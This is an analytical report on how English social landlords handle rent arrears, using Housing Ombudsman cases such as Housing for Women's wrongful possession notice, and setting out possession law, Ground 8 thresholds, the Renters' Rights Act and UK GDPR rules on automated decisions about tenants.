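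Better evidence comes from a ten-week trial in Wandsworth, which compared tenants who received reminder texts with a control group. *Tackling rent arrears with digital solutions in Wandsworth*, published by LOTI, London's local government innovation body, reports that the texts worked especially well for debts of £200 or less and that these accounts fell back into arrears less often. The control group matters because technical arrears clear on their own when the benefit arrives, so without one almost any message would seem to work.

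Frequent messages can also do harm. In a YouGov poll for Money and Mental Health's *50% of those behind on payments say they've had suicidal thoughts* (2023), 86% of people who received five or more letters or emails a month about missed payments felt harassed, compared with 47% of those who received four or fewer. The poll covered consumer credit, not rent, and only about 200 of its 2,069 respondents were behind on payments. Those who got the most messages probably also had the most debts, which may explain some of the difference. Among people who received at least five phone calls a month, 91% said the contact had harmed their mental health, so replacing every letter with a call would not solve the problem by itself.

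Haringey's tenant may have received far fewer than five letters a month, but he was distressed because the council kept telling him he was in arrears after it had agreed that he was not. Each letter alone was a routine step that the council could withdraw with an apology, but an apology means little if the same letter arrives a month later. The council's case for early notice is a good reason to send the first letter, but a much weaker reason to send another after staff have established that the benefit is on its way, because the tenant then learns nothing from it.

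## Housing for Women: a possession notice based on a wrong balance

Housing for Women, a small housing association, served a possession notice on a tenant over a debt that was wrong because payments she had made were missing from her account. In the Haringey case, software sent a tenant letters about a debt that cleared whenever his benefit arrived. The Housing Ombudsman's *Housing For Women (202309026)* (2024) does not attribute the association's letters or notice to software. It describes staff who dealt with the tenant throughout and took about five months to find the error.

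### From the first demand to the notice

The tenant lived with her children in a home she had rented since 2016. On 16 November 2022 the landlord told her she owed £10,223.13. She phoned the next day to say her account did not show all her payments. On 27 November the landlord wrote again, saying she owed £1,963.81 and had paid nothing in August or October. It never explained how it reached either figure.

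She replied that she had paid in August. She had not paid in October, but she thought earlier overpayments had left her in credit. She also listed three payments that seemed to be missing: £500 on 7 July 2021, £500 on 14 April 2022 and £606.96 on 7 July 2022. She sent bank statements to prove she had made them.

The landlord answered on 28 November that it did not believe any payments were missing, and promised to post her a rent statement. Two days later it wrote that it had not heard from her and would start legal proceedings. It said that if she did not attend a phone interview on 19 December, it would serve a notice and she would have to pay £355 in legal costs.

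She received the rent statement for 2022 on 5 January. It did not cover one of the three payments, which dated from 2021, so she asked for that year's statement too. On 9 January she sent bank statements again and asked how much she was supposed to owe and whether the legal action was on hold. The landlord served the notice on 23 January, with a letter saying that she had not reduced the arrears in a "satisfactory way". The Ombudsman counted at least five times between November and February when she reported an error.

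Published accounts differ on when the notice arrived, who issued it and who threatened legal action. The decision records the tenant saying on 27 December that she had received a notice, but also gives 23 January as the date of service. The Housing Ombudsman's press statement, *Housing for Women overhauls processes and safeguards* (2025), says the notice arrived two days after Christmas and came "from the court", but the landlord issued it, and no judge had looked at this tenant's balance. Inside Housing's *Ombudsman finds 'multiple failings' by landlord over £10,000 rent arrears error* reports that the figure fell after the tenant threatened legal action, but the decision says the landlord made the threats.

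### What staff could have checked

The tenant's claim was easy to check. Her three payments add up to £1,606.96. If the landlord had credited them and the rest of the account was right, the debt would have fallen from £1,963.81 to £356.85, less than a month's rent. If a full payment for August was also missing, she would have been in credit, as she believed.

Whoever answered her on 28 November could have checked the landlord's bank records for three payments on three known dates. Rereading the rent account could not replace that check, because any payment the finance team had not posted would be missing from the account.

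Whoever wrote to the tenant on 30 November could have read her emails, or the landlord's own reply to her two days earlier, before claiming not to have heard from her. The person preparing the notice could also have asked why the first demand was more than £8,000 higher than the second, since such a large correction was a good reason to doubt the new balance.

In its *Severe Maladministration Determination Review of Practice* (2025), Housing for Women admits that problems with posting payments hid the true state of the account. The finance team could have compared the money in the bank with the money credited to tenants. The landlord also blames the unnecessary notice on a lack of oversight by senior managers, who could have asked for proof of the debt before anyone served the notice.

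Having a person decide protects a tenant only if that person checks the data and has reason to stop when the data look wrong. This tenant had supplied the evidence for that check, but nothing in the decision or the landlord's review suggests that an unanswered query prevented staff from taking the next step. A simple program that blocked notices while a query was open would have protected her better than the staff did, but one that relied on the balance alone would have done no better.

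### Proving the landlord's records wrong

To challenge the balance, the tenant had to compare her bank records with the landlord's record of her payments, which the landlord controlled. She asked five times for her login to its online rent portal. On 6 January staff said they would speak to the IT team, but the Ombudsman found no record that they had. One employee said a colleague had contacted the tenant about it, but the colleague denied having been asked to. The tenant still had no access in August 2023, nine months after her first request.

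Housing advisers expect to do this work for tenants. Shelter's *Advising a social tenant with rent arrears* recommends adding up every rent payment in the tenant's bank statements and comparing the total with the landlord's statement. It also recommends looking for benefit deductions, cash payments and payments made by someone else for the tenant. This is sound advice, but a tenant who paid in cash and lost the receipts may have no records to compare. The Housing for Women tenant had good records but could not get anyone to look at them.

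Consumer credit firms work under a different rule. *CONC 7.14 Settlements, disputed and deadlocked debt*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook for lenders and debt collectors, requires the firm to establish that the amount is correct, rather than the customer to disprove it. The rule doesn't cover ordinary rent arrears, but the reason for it applies equally to them, since a landlord can see both its bank receipts and its rent accounts, while a tenant can see only their own payments.

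Under the Ministry of Justice's *Pre-Action Protocol for Possession Claims by Social Landlords*, social landlords should give any tenant who asks a statement showing every charge, every payment and a running total from the date the arrears began. A tenant can use this to find a missing payment in minutes.

In the Housing Ombudsman's *Citizen Housing (202300932)* (2024), a tenant accused another landlord of fraudulently adding arrears to his account. The landlord took only 13 days to reply with a statement covering almost three years. The Ombudsman checked the figures and found that payments had fallen £2,081.37 short of the rent over that period, so the tenant was mistaken. Checking a disputed balance therefore helps landlords too, because they can prove the debt when it is real.

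### The complaint that nobody answered in time

The tenant complained formally on 8 February 2023. She asked the landlord to find the missing payments, give her access to the portal and confirm whether the legal action was on hold. She said the situation was overwhelming and had affected her mental health. The landlord did not acknowledge the complaint or reply when she chased it on 26 March.

The landlord's reply is dated 13 April, 45 working days after the complaint, although its policy allowed ten. The landlord said it had found the missing payments and withdrawn the legal action. It offered £25 for the "confusion" and £25 for the delay. It also proposed to set compensation against her arrears, but did not say whether she had any.

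The tenant says she never received this letter. The Ombudsman could not establish whether the landlord had sent it, and the landlord failed to give her a copy when she asked. She went to the Ombudsman on 13 June, still believing she might lose her home. The Ombudsman wrote to the landlord on 19 June and 27 July, then issued a complaint handling failure order on 7 August. The Ombudsman typically uses these orders when a landlord has not moved a complaint through its own procedure (Housing Ombudsman, *Ombudsman sees improved compliance, but record levels of complaint handling failure orders*, 2023).

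The landlord did not comply. On 15 August the Ombudsman decided to treat the complaints procedure as complete, so that it could investigate without a final reply. The same day the landlord told the Ombudsman about its letter of 13 April and said it had closed the complaint because the tenant had not responded. It had taken her silence to mean that she was satisfied, although in November it had given her supposed silence as a reason to start legal action. A phone call or a second email in April could have spared her months of fear.

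The landlord mishandled other complaints too. Housing Today's *Ombudsman reports issuing 52 complaint handling failure orders to social landlords* (2023) lists five orders against Housing for Women between July and September 2023. That was nearly a tenth of the national total, although the landlord had fewer than a thousand homes.

### When a dispute should stop arrears action

Housing for Women should have paused the arrears process on 17 November, when the tenant first reported missing payments. Until staff had checked, they did not know whether she owed enough to justify a notice, or owed anything. She couldn't end the threat by paying, because nobody would tell her the right amount. A pause would have done the landlord little harm, as it could still have served a notice a few weeks later if the debt had proved genuine. The Ombudsman held that the landlord's "first objective" should have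 been to investigate the missing payments and tell her clearly what it had found.

For this to work, the staff who handle complaints and the staff who chase arrears must know what each other are doing. Peabody's teams apparently did not when a tenant queried her balance after the landlord had failed to credit £435 to her. She sent further questions on 27 September 2023 and followed up twice. The Housing Ombudsman found that on 23 October the complaints team emailed to apologise for the delay, and the income team wrote the same day that she had not responded to previous contact.

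A complaint about a notice is not necessarily a dispute about the debt. This distinction matters because landlords might object that tenants could delay any notice simply by complaining. In the Housing Ombudsman's *London Borough of Newham (202339968)* (2026), a tenant asked the council to cancel a notice because he had promised to make a payment that month. He owed more than 40 weeks' rent and had broken earlier promises, and the Ombudsman found nothing wrong with the council's decision to serve the notice or to keep it in place. However, it criticised the council's slow replies to his complaint, which left him uncertain "while enforcement action remained live".

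Some disputes concern only part of the debt. In the Housing Ombudsman's *Notting Hill Genesis (202332671)* (2025), a tenant was withholding her service charges until the landlord answered her questions about them. She had also told the landlord that she would make a payment on 24 February 2023. Payments took two or three days to reach her account, and on 27 February the landlord served a notice for £1,559.43. Once her payment appeared, the balance for that day was £783.04, about half the amount on the notice.

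The Ombudsman said the landlord should have checked for the payment first, and ordered £100 in compensation. It also held that the landlord was entitled to serve the notice because some debt remained. The landlord conceded that further legal action would be disproportionate while the dispute over service charges was unresolved. So the Ombudsman does not treat every dispute as a reason not to serve a notice, and the case for a pause depends on what the tenant is disputing and how much of the debt is in doubt.

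The FCA's rule for consumer credit is a workable test for when to pause arrears action. A firm must suspend recovery when a customer disputes a debt on grounds that are valid or may be valid, and a wrong amount counts as a valid ground. The firm must then investigate and report the outcome. Under this test, a landlord would have stopped for the Housing for Women tenant, who could name the dates and amounts of her missing payments, but not for the man in Newham. The pause would end once the landlord had given the tenant a proper answer, so the landlord would control its length.

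Tenants may not realise that the Ombudsman can help with such cases, because it states in its guide *Rent and service charges* that it does not look at complaints about a landlord issuing a possession notice. However, it examined such complaints in the Newham and Notting Hill Genesis cases.

### The findings and the review

In July 2024 the Housing Ombudsman found severe maladministration in how Housing for Women handled both the rent account and the complaint. It ordered the landlord to pay £2,500, including £2,000 for the rent account. The chief executive had to apologise in person and in writing. The landlord also had to give the tenant her portal login and tell her whether she owed any rent. Twenty months after the first demand, it had still not told her this clearly.

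The Ombudsman also ordered a wider review by a team independent of the service at fault, because other tenants might have had the same problem. Housing for Women's director of operations carried it out, and the landlord says the Ombudsman agreed to this choice. He had been in post for only three months, so he could hardly have caused the failures, but he was still a senior manager reviewing his own organisation.

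He and two colleagues compared every rent account with the payments received, a manageable job for a landlord with 839 homes (Housing Ombudsman, *Landlord Performance*, 2025). The landlord then said it was confident that its accounts were correct. The Ombudsman had ordered it to report how many other tenants had had similar problems, but its report gives no figure.

The landlord also told the Ombudsman that many of the failings were due to one member of staff, whose performance it was managing at the time and whom it later dismissed. This can only be part of the explanation, because the landlord's own review also found fault with the finance team and senior managers, and because a process that lets one poor officer take a disputed debt as far as a possession notice is itself flawed.

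### What the landlord changed

Housing for Women says its head of housing must now approve every possession notice before staff serve it. Whether this would have helped the tenant depends on what the head of housing looks at. If they had seen only the rent account and the letter of 30 November, they would have found a debt of almost £2,000 and a tenant who apparently never replied, and might well have approved the notice. If they had also seen her emails and the bank receipts, they would have had good reason to refuse. Staff now record all contact with tenants in one system, which should make the emails easier to find.

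The heads of housing and finance also meet every quarter to check that payments have gone to the right accounts. This is probably the most useful change, because it deals with the original error. The latest of the three payments the tenant listed was from July 2022, four months before the first demand, so a thorough quarterly check would have found all three before that demand.

Since December 2023 an outside company, Touchstone, has handled arrears for the landlord up to the point of a notice. A tenant who sends Touchstone a bank statement depends on its staff to pass the evidence to the landlord's finance team. The landlord concluded that it no longer needed to review staff training on rent accounts, because it had outsourced arrears handling and had a specialist income officer. But the Ombudsman had asked for the review partly to make sure officers investigated tenants' concerns thoroughly,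 and the landlord's staff must still do that when Touchstone passes on a dispute.

The landlord has also introduced risk assessments for vulnerable tenants in arrears, monthly reviews of cases close to a notice, and quality checks on complaint replies. Its published list of changes includes no rule to pause arrears action when a tenant disputes the balance. Such a rule could have protected this tenant as early as the day after the first demand, when she phoned to say that payments were missing.

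## What possession law requires before a tenant is evicted for arrears

Housing for Women did not need a judge's approval to serve a possession notice, but it would have needed it to evict the tenant. A social landlord in England seeking possession for arrears should first follow a pre-action protocol. It must then normally serve a valid notice and prove a ground for possession, meaning a legal reason for ending the tenancy, in the county court. Software can check some of these requirements because they are dates and sums, but others depend on what is reasonable for a particular household. Under Ground 8, the judge normally has no power to consider what is reasonable.

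Landlords brought 23,635 possession claims between April and June 2026, 6% more than a year earlier, according to *Possession claims after section 21* (Sidki, 2026). Cornerstone Barristers' *Grounds for possession under the Renters’ Rights Act 2025* puts the average time from claim to possession at 33.8 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. A tenant who paid nothing towards a rent of £120 a week would owe another £4,056 after that time, so both sides have reason to settle before the claim starts.

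### Before the claim

The Ministry of Justice's protocol applies to councils and housing associations. As soon as reasonably possible after a tenant falls into arrears, the landlord should contact them to discuss the cause, their finances and benefits, and repayment. If it does this by letter, it should write to each joint tenant separately. Landlord and tenant should try to agree affordable instalments, based on any income and spending the tenant has disclosed.

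The landlord should also send a rent statement every quarter, whether or not the tenant asks for one. A statement covering the summer of 2021 would have shown the Housing for Women tenant her first missing payment more than a year before the first demand.

Under the protocol, the landlord should offer to help the tenant claim benefits, and should contact the benefit office, with the tenant's consent, before taking enforcement action. It should not start a court claim against a tenant who can show that they have supplied all the evidence for a benefit claim, can reasonably expect to qualify, and have paid whatever the benefit will not cover.

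If a landlord knows that a tenant is particularly vulnerable, it should consider early on whether the tenant has the mental capacity to defend a court case and whether the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits disability discrimination, is relevant. A council should also consider whether the tenant needs a care assessment. If a tenant has told the landlord about their health in a complaint, as Haringey's tenant had, the landlord can hardly say it was unaware because the arrears system had no flag.

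After serving the notice, the landlord should try to speak to the tenant again and send them a copy of the protocol. If the tenant agrees to pay the current rent plus a reasonable amount towards the debt, and does so, the landlord should postpone court proceedings. If the tenant stops paying as agreed, the landlord should warn them and set a clear deadline for catching up. At least ten days before the hearing, the landlord should send an up-to-date rent statement and disclose what it knows about the tenant's benefit position. It should also advise the tenant to attend, and record that advice.

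If a landlord unreasonably ignores the protocol, the judge may adjourn the claim or order the landlord to pay costs. The judge may also dismiss the claim, unless the landlord relies on a mandatory ground, meaning one where the judge must order possession once the landlord has proved it.

### The notice

Most housing association tenants have an assured tenancy, which the landlord can normally end only by serving a section 8 notice and proving a ground for possession. According to Shelter's *Assured tenancy mandatory grounds from 1 May 2026*, the notice must list the grounds, explain how they apply and give a date after which court proceedings can start. A judge can excuse a missing or defective notice if that would be just and equitable, except when the landlord relies on Ground 8. Landlords that use Ground 8 would therefore benefit most from software that checks the paperwork.

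The software must first select the right rules, because assured tenancies have had two sets since May 2026. The government's *Implementing the Renters' Rights Act* (2026) tells housing associations to keep using the old forms, grounds and notice periods for social housing until October 2027. The new rules already apply to homes they let at market rent. A program that chose a form by type of landlord would therefore choose the wrong one for either the social or the market-rent homes. If someone has entered the wrong tenancy type, the program can also check dates against the wrong rules, even if its calculations are correct.

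### Grounds that leave the decision to the judge

On a discretionary ground, the landlord must prove the ground and persuade the judge that an order is reasonable. Assured tenancies have two discretionary grounds concerning rent, Ground 10 for arrears and Ground 11 for persistent late payment. Council tenants usually have secure tenancies, where the arrears ground is also discretionary. The judge can consider why the debt arose, whether the tenant is now paying and what eviction would do to the household. The judge may also hold it against a tenant if they unreasonably ignored the protocol.

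In a Scottish case from 2026, these circumstances prevented an eviction. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears such cases in Scotland, refused to order the eviction of a tenant who had young children and owed £8,554. The landlord appealed. Scottish Housing News' *Upper Tribunal upholds refusal of eviction order despite rent arrears* reports that the Upper Tribunal dismissed the appeal because the first tribunal was entitled to give greater weight to the family's likely homelessness.

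The Upper Tribunal found only that the first tribunal was entitled to refuse eviction, so another family owing £8,554 could still reasonably be evicted. The case also concerned private renting, and Scottish decisions don't bind English courts. But it shows why a program cannot predict the outcome from the rent account alone.

### Ground 8: when proof of the debt is enough

Ground 8 is the mandatory ground for serious arrears. For a housing association's social tenants, it applies when they owe two months' rent if they pay monthly, or eight weeks' rent if they pay weekly. The tenant must owe at least that much both when the landlord serves the notice and at the hearing. If so, the judge must order possession, normally within 14 days, but can allow up to 42 days in cases of exceptional hardship.

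A small difference in arrears can decide whether a tenant loses their home under Ground 8. If the rent is £120 a week, the threshold of eight weeks' rent is £960. A tenant who owes that much at the hearing loses the home, but if they owe £950, Ground 8 fails and the landlord must rely on a discretionary ground or drop the claim. The tenant can therefore defeat Ground 8 by paying the debt down to just below the threshold before the hearing, and they at least know how much they need to pay.

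A tenant can reach the threshold quickly. Suppose rent is due monthly in advance, and a tenant who has lost their job claims Universal Credit on 1 January. By 1 February the tenant owes two months' rent, which is enough for a Ground 8 notice, but the five-week wait for the first payment won't end for another few days. A program that served notices at the threshold would serve one then, even though the tenant may be below the threshold by the hearing, because the payment should bring the debt back down.

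If the benefit is still late at the hearing, Shelter warns that under the old Ground 8 the court cannot adjourn to await the outcome of the benefit claim. The leading case is *North British Housing v Matthews* (Court of Appeal, 2004). Legal Action Group's *Renters (Reform) Bill* argues that social tenants avoid the worst effects of this rule because the protocol tells landlords not to bring possession claims in these circumstances. It adds that a judge can't dismiss a Ground 8 claim because the landlord broke the protocol, but may be able to adjourn it. So although the court cannot adjourn because the benefit is late, it might still do so because the landlord should not have started the case.

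### Which tenants the Renters' Rights Act protects

The Renters' Rights Act 2025 made Ground 8 harder to use by raising the arrears threshold and doubling the notice period. It also requires courts to ignore arrears that exist only because the tenant has not yet received Universal Credit they are entitled to. As of December 2026, most of the tenants this report covers do not yet benefit from any of these changes.

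| Tenancy in England | Ground 8 threshold | Minimum notice on Ground 8 | Unpaid Universal Credit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private assured tenancy | 3 months or 13 weeks | 4 weeks | Ignored | New rules since 1 May 2026 |
| Housing association, market rent | 3 months or 13 weeks | 4 weeks | Ignored | New rules since 1 May 2026 |
| Housing association, social housing | 2 months or 8 weeks | 2 weeks | Counts as arrears | Old rules until October 2027 |
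| Council secure tenancy | No Ground 8 | Not applicable | Judge can weigh it | The Act's tenancy reforms do not apply |

Shelter gives the example of Amira, a housing association tenant with two children whose Universal Credit arrived late after her working hours changed. Her rent is £550 a month and she owes £1,650, or three months' rent. Under the old rules, which still apply to her, she must pay more than £550 before the hearing to get her arrears below two months' rent. If £600 of the debt were Universal Credit she was still waiting for, a court applying the new rules would count only £1,050, which is below both the new threshold of £1,650 and the old one of £1,100. A private tenant with the same debt would therefore have a complete defence to Ground 8 today.

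Shelter's *Social housing and the Renters' Rights Act Q&A* (2026) acknowledges that some housing association tenants now have less legal protection than private tenants. Until October 2027, housing associations can still use section 21 to end an assured shorthold tenancy without giving a reason. This is a less secure form of tenancy that they may use for new tenants. Shelter expects these tenants to remain well protected in practice because social landlords must follow the protocol and should use section 21 only as a last resort. That may be true of careful landlords, but for now these tenants depend on their landlord's restraint for protection that private tenants have by law.

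The new treatment of Universal Credit will also be hard to automate, because the landlord's rent account doesn't show how much benefit the tenant is entitled to or why it has not arrived. Only the Department for Work and Pensions can confirm that. Cornerstone Barristers expect tenants to raise the point just before the hearing, followed by long adjournments while the department replies. Landlords could avoid some of these delays by asking the department before they serve the notice, as social landlords are already expected to do under the protocol.

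### What software can verify

Most of the requirements have a part that software can check and a part that needs judgment.

| Requirement | Software can verify | A person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Early contact | That someone called, or wrote to each joint tenant | Whether they discussed the cause of the debt |
| Affordable repayment | That the tenant is keeping up the instalments | Whether the tenant can afford them |
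| Rent statements | That each one went out on time | Whether this tenant can understand it |
| Pending benefit claim | The claim date and the tenant's own payments | Whether the tenant can reasonably expect to qualify |
| Vulnerability | That the file contains a flag | Capacity to defend the case, disability, need for care |
| Notice | The form, the grounds listed and the dates | Whether the explanation fits the facts |
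| Amount owed | Charges minus payments, compared with the threshold | Whether the tenancy agreement allows each charge |
| Mandatory ground | That the landlord invited the tenant's views and wrote down its reasons | Whether eviction is proportionate |
| Discretionary ground | That rent is unpaid or often late | Whether eviction is reasonable |

A landlord could use the middle column to block a notice automatically. If nobody has contacted the tenant, or the notice period is a day short, the program should stop the case without needing a manager's judgement. But a case that passes all these checks isn't necessarily ready for court. For example, the tenant may have signed a repayment plan in a panic that they could never afford, and the program would record only that they broke it.

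### Who decides whether eviction is reasonable

A judge will consider whether eviction is reasonable if a housing association uses Ground 10, but normally can't do so if it uses Ground 8 and proves the debt. Under Ground 8, the officer or manager who decides to proceed may therefore be the last person who can take account of the tenant's children, their illness or a benefit claim that has gone wrong. This makes the case for careful human review stronger on a mandatory ground, such as Ground 8, than on a discretionary one, such as Ground 10.

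Ground 8 moves much of the discretion over eviction from the judge to the landlord, who has an interest in the outcome and doesn't have to explain its decision in open court in the same way. According to Shelter, landlords usually put Grounds 8, 10 and 11 on the same notice and can choose at the hearing which to rely on. Two tenants who each owe ten weeks' rent may therefore get different results because one landlord's representative insisted on Ground 8 and the other's did not. Landlords could argue that a fixed threshold is fairer because it treats everyone with the same debt alike, whichever judge hears the case, but that would require them to use Ground 8 against everyone above the threshold.

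The protocol partly makes up for this. Before a social landlord brings a claim in which the court must in principle order possession, it should write to the occupants to explain why it intends to do so and ask about any personal circumstances they want it to consider. It should then consider their reply and, if it goes ahead, give brief written reasons. It must also tell the court whether it has taken these steps. For Ground 8, they are the closest equivalent to a judge considering whether eviction is reasonable. Software can send the letter and draft the reasons, but if nobody reads the reply, those reasons won't reflect a decision made by a person.

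A tenant can also defend the claim by disputing the debt or bringing a counterclaim, for instance over disrepair, which may reduce what they owe. If they argue that eviction would be disability discrimination, the court may then have to examine the landlord's decision. Local Government Lawyer's *Hoarding tenant fails in High Court challenge to grant of possession order* describes a tenant of Richmond Housing Partnership who hoarded and owed about £18,000. The Official Solicitor represented her because she lacked the capacity to conduct the case herself. She argued that the county court judge had been wrong to find that the landlord had acted proportionately, but the High Court disagreed and upheld the possession order.

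The landlord won, but it had to defend its decision as well as prove the debt. According to Nearly Legal's *What else to do?* (2025), the landlord relied on Ground 8 along with antisocial behaviour by the tenant's son, refusal to allow access for repairs, and damage to the home. These other complaints make the case a poor guide to how a court would treat the same defence in a claim based only on arrears, but it is more useful for understanding what records a landlord needs. If a landlord can show only that the arrears passed eight weeks, it cannot answer a court that asks what else it tried.

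### Wargrave: a charge the contract did not allow

Part of a debt may not be legally due even when it has been calculated correctly. Two tenants in their 70s, who rented a flat from Wargrave on Thames Housing Association in Berkshire, paid separate charges for electricity and water in addition to rent and a service charge. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* reports that the tenants stopped using their underfloor heating, which they believed was unsafe, and stopped paying the electricity charge.

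The association claimed possession for breach of the tenancy agreement. It argued that the electricity charge also covered power for the communal areas. The tenants said it covered only the electricity for heating their own flat. A circuit judge found them in breach and made a suspended possession order.

The tenants could not afford a lawyer, so they borrowed money from a relative to pay £1,488 for a subscription to an AI legal research tool, and they appealed. In the High Court, Mr Justice Sweeting held that the electricity charge did not cover communal areas or services. The disputed sums were therefore "not wholly recoverable" under the clause the association had relied on. Both sides agreed that the possession order could not stand.

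In a later ruling on costs, [2026] EWHC 3000 (KB), the judge ordered the association to reimburse the subscription. Rose (2026) reports in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* that the judge found the tool had made "a real contribution" to how the tenants presented their case. The association objected that the subscription was an ordinary overhead. The judge thought it would be odd if lawyers could use AI in litigation but litigants in person effectively could not. He stressed that other tenants would not automatically recover such costs, and noted that this couple had used a specialist tool, not a general chatbot.

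Wargrave was an unusual arrears case because the tenants withheld the money deliberately and the association did not claim on Ground 8. But the same mistake could decide a Ground 8 case. Suppose a tenant's rent is £120 a week and the account shows arrears of £990, £30 above the threshold. If £40 of that is a charge the tenancy agreement doesn't allow, the tenant owes only £950 and Ground 8 fails. The landlord may have recorded every charge and payment accurately, and a program that checked the addition would find no error.

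A manager who reviewed only the account would not find it either. The circuit judge had the tenancy agreement and heard both sides but still made an order that could not stand, so even a judge's review is no guarantee. The landlord can reduce the risk by having a lawyer identify the clause in each standard tenancy agreement that allows each type of charge. Staff would then enter those clauses in the rent system, and the program could stop any claim that included a charge without one. This careful work is needed only once for each standard agreement, but a lawyer's mistake would affect every tenant with that agreement. A challenge from one tenant should therefore prompt the landlord to recheck the clause for all of them.

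Such challenges will probably become more common, and many will be bad. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports property lawyers' complaints about long, often meritless AI-written challenges citing nonexistent law. A challenge that cites an invented case may still be right that the charge is invalid, so a housing officer who is tempted to dismiss it still needs someone to read the clause before the landlord goes to court.

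## What data protection law says about automated decisions on tenants

Data protection law deals with automated decisions more directly than possession law, which determines when a landlord may serve a notice but doesn't expressly require a person to decide to serve one. Until February 2026 the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, banned most automated decisions that seriously affected people. It now generally allows them, as long as the organisation provides certain safeguards for the person affected. A landlord that let software serve possession notices without anyone checking the case first would therefore not necessarily break data protection law.

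### From a ban to a right of challenge

The old rule, Article 22, gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The text, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, made exceptions for decisions that were necessary for a contract with the person, required or authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this rule with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The government's summary of the Act describes a "more permissive framework". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, called the change a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA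 world*, the change is not retroactive, so the old rule applies to a notice that software served in January 2026.

Article 22C sets out the safeguards. When a landlord makes a decision that is both significant and solely automated, it must:

- give the tenant information about the decision
- let the tenant make representations, which means putting their side of the case
- let the tenant have a person at the landlord intervene
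- let the tenant contest the decision.

The landlord owes these duties even if it bought the software from someone else, as Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) points out.

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says the explanation must be about the particular decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. A tenant who received a possession notice would need to know which charges and payments the software counted, over what period, and why it issued a notice instead of another reminder. The person who reviews the decision should see all the data the system used, consider any new evidence from the tenant and have the authority to change the outcome.

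A landlord must act on a tenant's request without undue delay and within a month, or three months if the request is complex. A housing association needs to give a social tenant only two weeks' notice under Ground 8, so it could start a court claim before its deadline for reviewing the notice. Article 22C doesn't require it to wait for the review. The court hearing can't replace the review, because the article requires intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for using the data, which here is the landlord.

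Under the new approach, software can immediately accept a tenant's offer, made at eleven at night, to pay £10 a week towards the arrears, without the landlord having to fit that decision into one of the old exceptions. But a right to challenge decisions helps tenants only if they use it and their landlord listens. The Housing for Women tenant challenged her balance repeatedly, and her landlord still served the notice. The right would have helped a tenant who was too ill to open the letter even less.

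### Health data and the need for automation

Article 22B is stricter about "special category" data, which includes health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A landlord may not base a significant, solely automated decision even partly on such data unless the tenant explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with the tenant, or the law requires or authorises the decision. In the last two cases, the landlord must also show a substantial public interest.

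Explicit consent would be hard to obtain properly, because a tenant who fears eviction may not feel free to refuse. According to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), the legal route does not require a statute that mentions automation. A landlord with a general legal power might rely on that power if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use it.

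Article 22B can make a program that takes tenants' health into account harder to justify than one that doesn't. A program that withholds a notice when it finds a mental health flag on the tenant's file uses health data, so the landlord must satisfy Article 22B. A program that used no health data would avoid this stricter rule, but it would serve the notice even on a tenant in crisis. If an officer makes the decision, Article 22B doesn't apply and the officer can consider the illness, although the landlord still needs a lawful reason to hold and use the health data.

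Article 22B would probably not apply to a model that uses only payment data, even if the model gave disabled tenants higher risk scores on average. In the ICO's view, an inference counts as special category data if the organisation intends to make it, or intends to treat someone differently because of it. An accidental correlation may still be unfair or discriminatory under other rules.

A landlord also needs a lawful basis for using the data. A council would probably rely on its public task, and a housing association on the tenancy contract or its legitimate interests. All of these require the automated processing to be necessary, though not indispensable. The ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) says that speed and consistency are not enough on their own, and that processing isn't necessary if the organisation could reasonably achieve its purpose by less intrusive means.

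The ICO is fairly generous about the necessity test in one example, where an employer expects more job applications than its staff can readily read. Possession notices are far less numerous. If a landlord serves ten a week and an officer needs half an hour to decide each one, the decisions take five hours a week, and the landlord would find it difficult to argue that it had to automate them. For notices, the necessity test may therefore be a bigger obstacle to automation than Articles 22A to 22D.

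### The regulator's draft test

The ICO's draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out three conditions that must all hold for the safeguards to apply. The system must make a decision about a person, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and there must be no meaningful human involvement. For example, leaving a tenant off RentSense's list for a week would rarely have a significant effect, so the safeguards would rarely apply, even if no officer had considered that tenant.

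For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO looks for a reviewer who can influence the decision and has the authority to change it. The review should happen while it can still affect the outcome. The reviewer should take into account the data and factors behind the decision, and have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision. If software serves 40 notices a month and a manager checks five of them, the other 35 are solely automated. The review must also happen before the landlord applies the decision to the tenant. If a tenant phones about a mistaken notice and an officer withdraws it, the officer has provided the intervention that Article 22C requires, but the original decision was still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement.

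The ICO's draft guidance says organisations "should" keep a record of how the human took part. The ICO uses "must" only for legal requirements, so the draft presents this record as good practice. Landlords would still be wise to keep one, because without it they would have little evidence to show the regulator if a tenant said that nobody had read the file.

A person can meet this test and still miss an error. In one example that the ICO accepts as meaningful human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for frequent lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. A housing officer who reviewed the rent account before serving a notice would be doing much the same, but the Housing for Women account was wrong, and the proof was in the tenant's emails. Under the draft, someone reviewing a decision after a challenge should consider the tenant's new evidence,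 while someone reviewing it beforehand need only consider what the decision was based on. Landlords would do better to apply the wider standard to both reviews.

Article 22A also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which here means using software to assess or predict a tenant's behaviour. An officer can check a reason such as "missed two instalments" against the account, but can only accept a risk score of 87 or guess that it is wrong.

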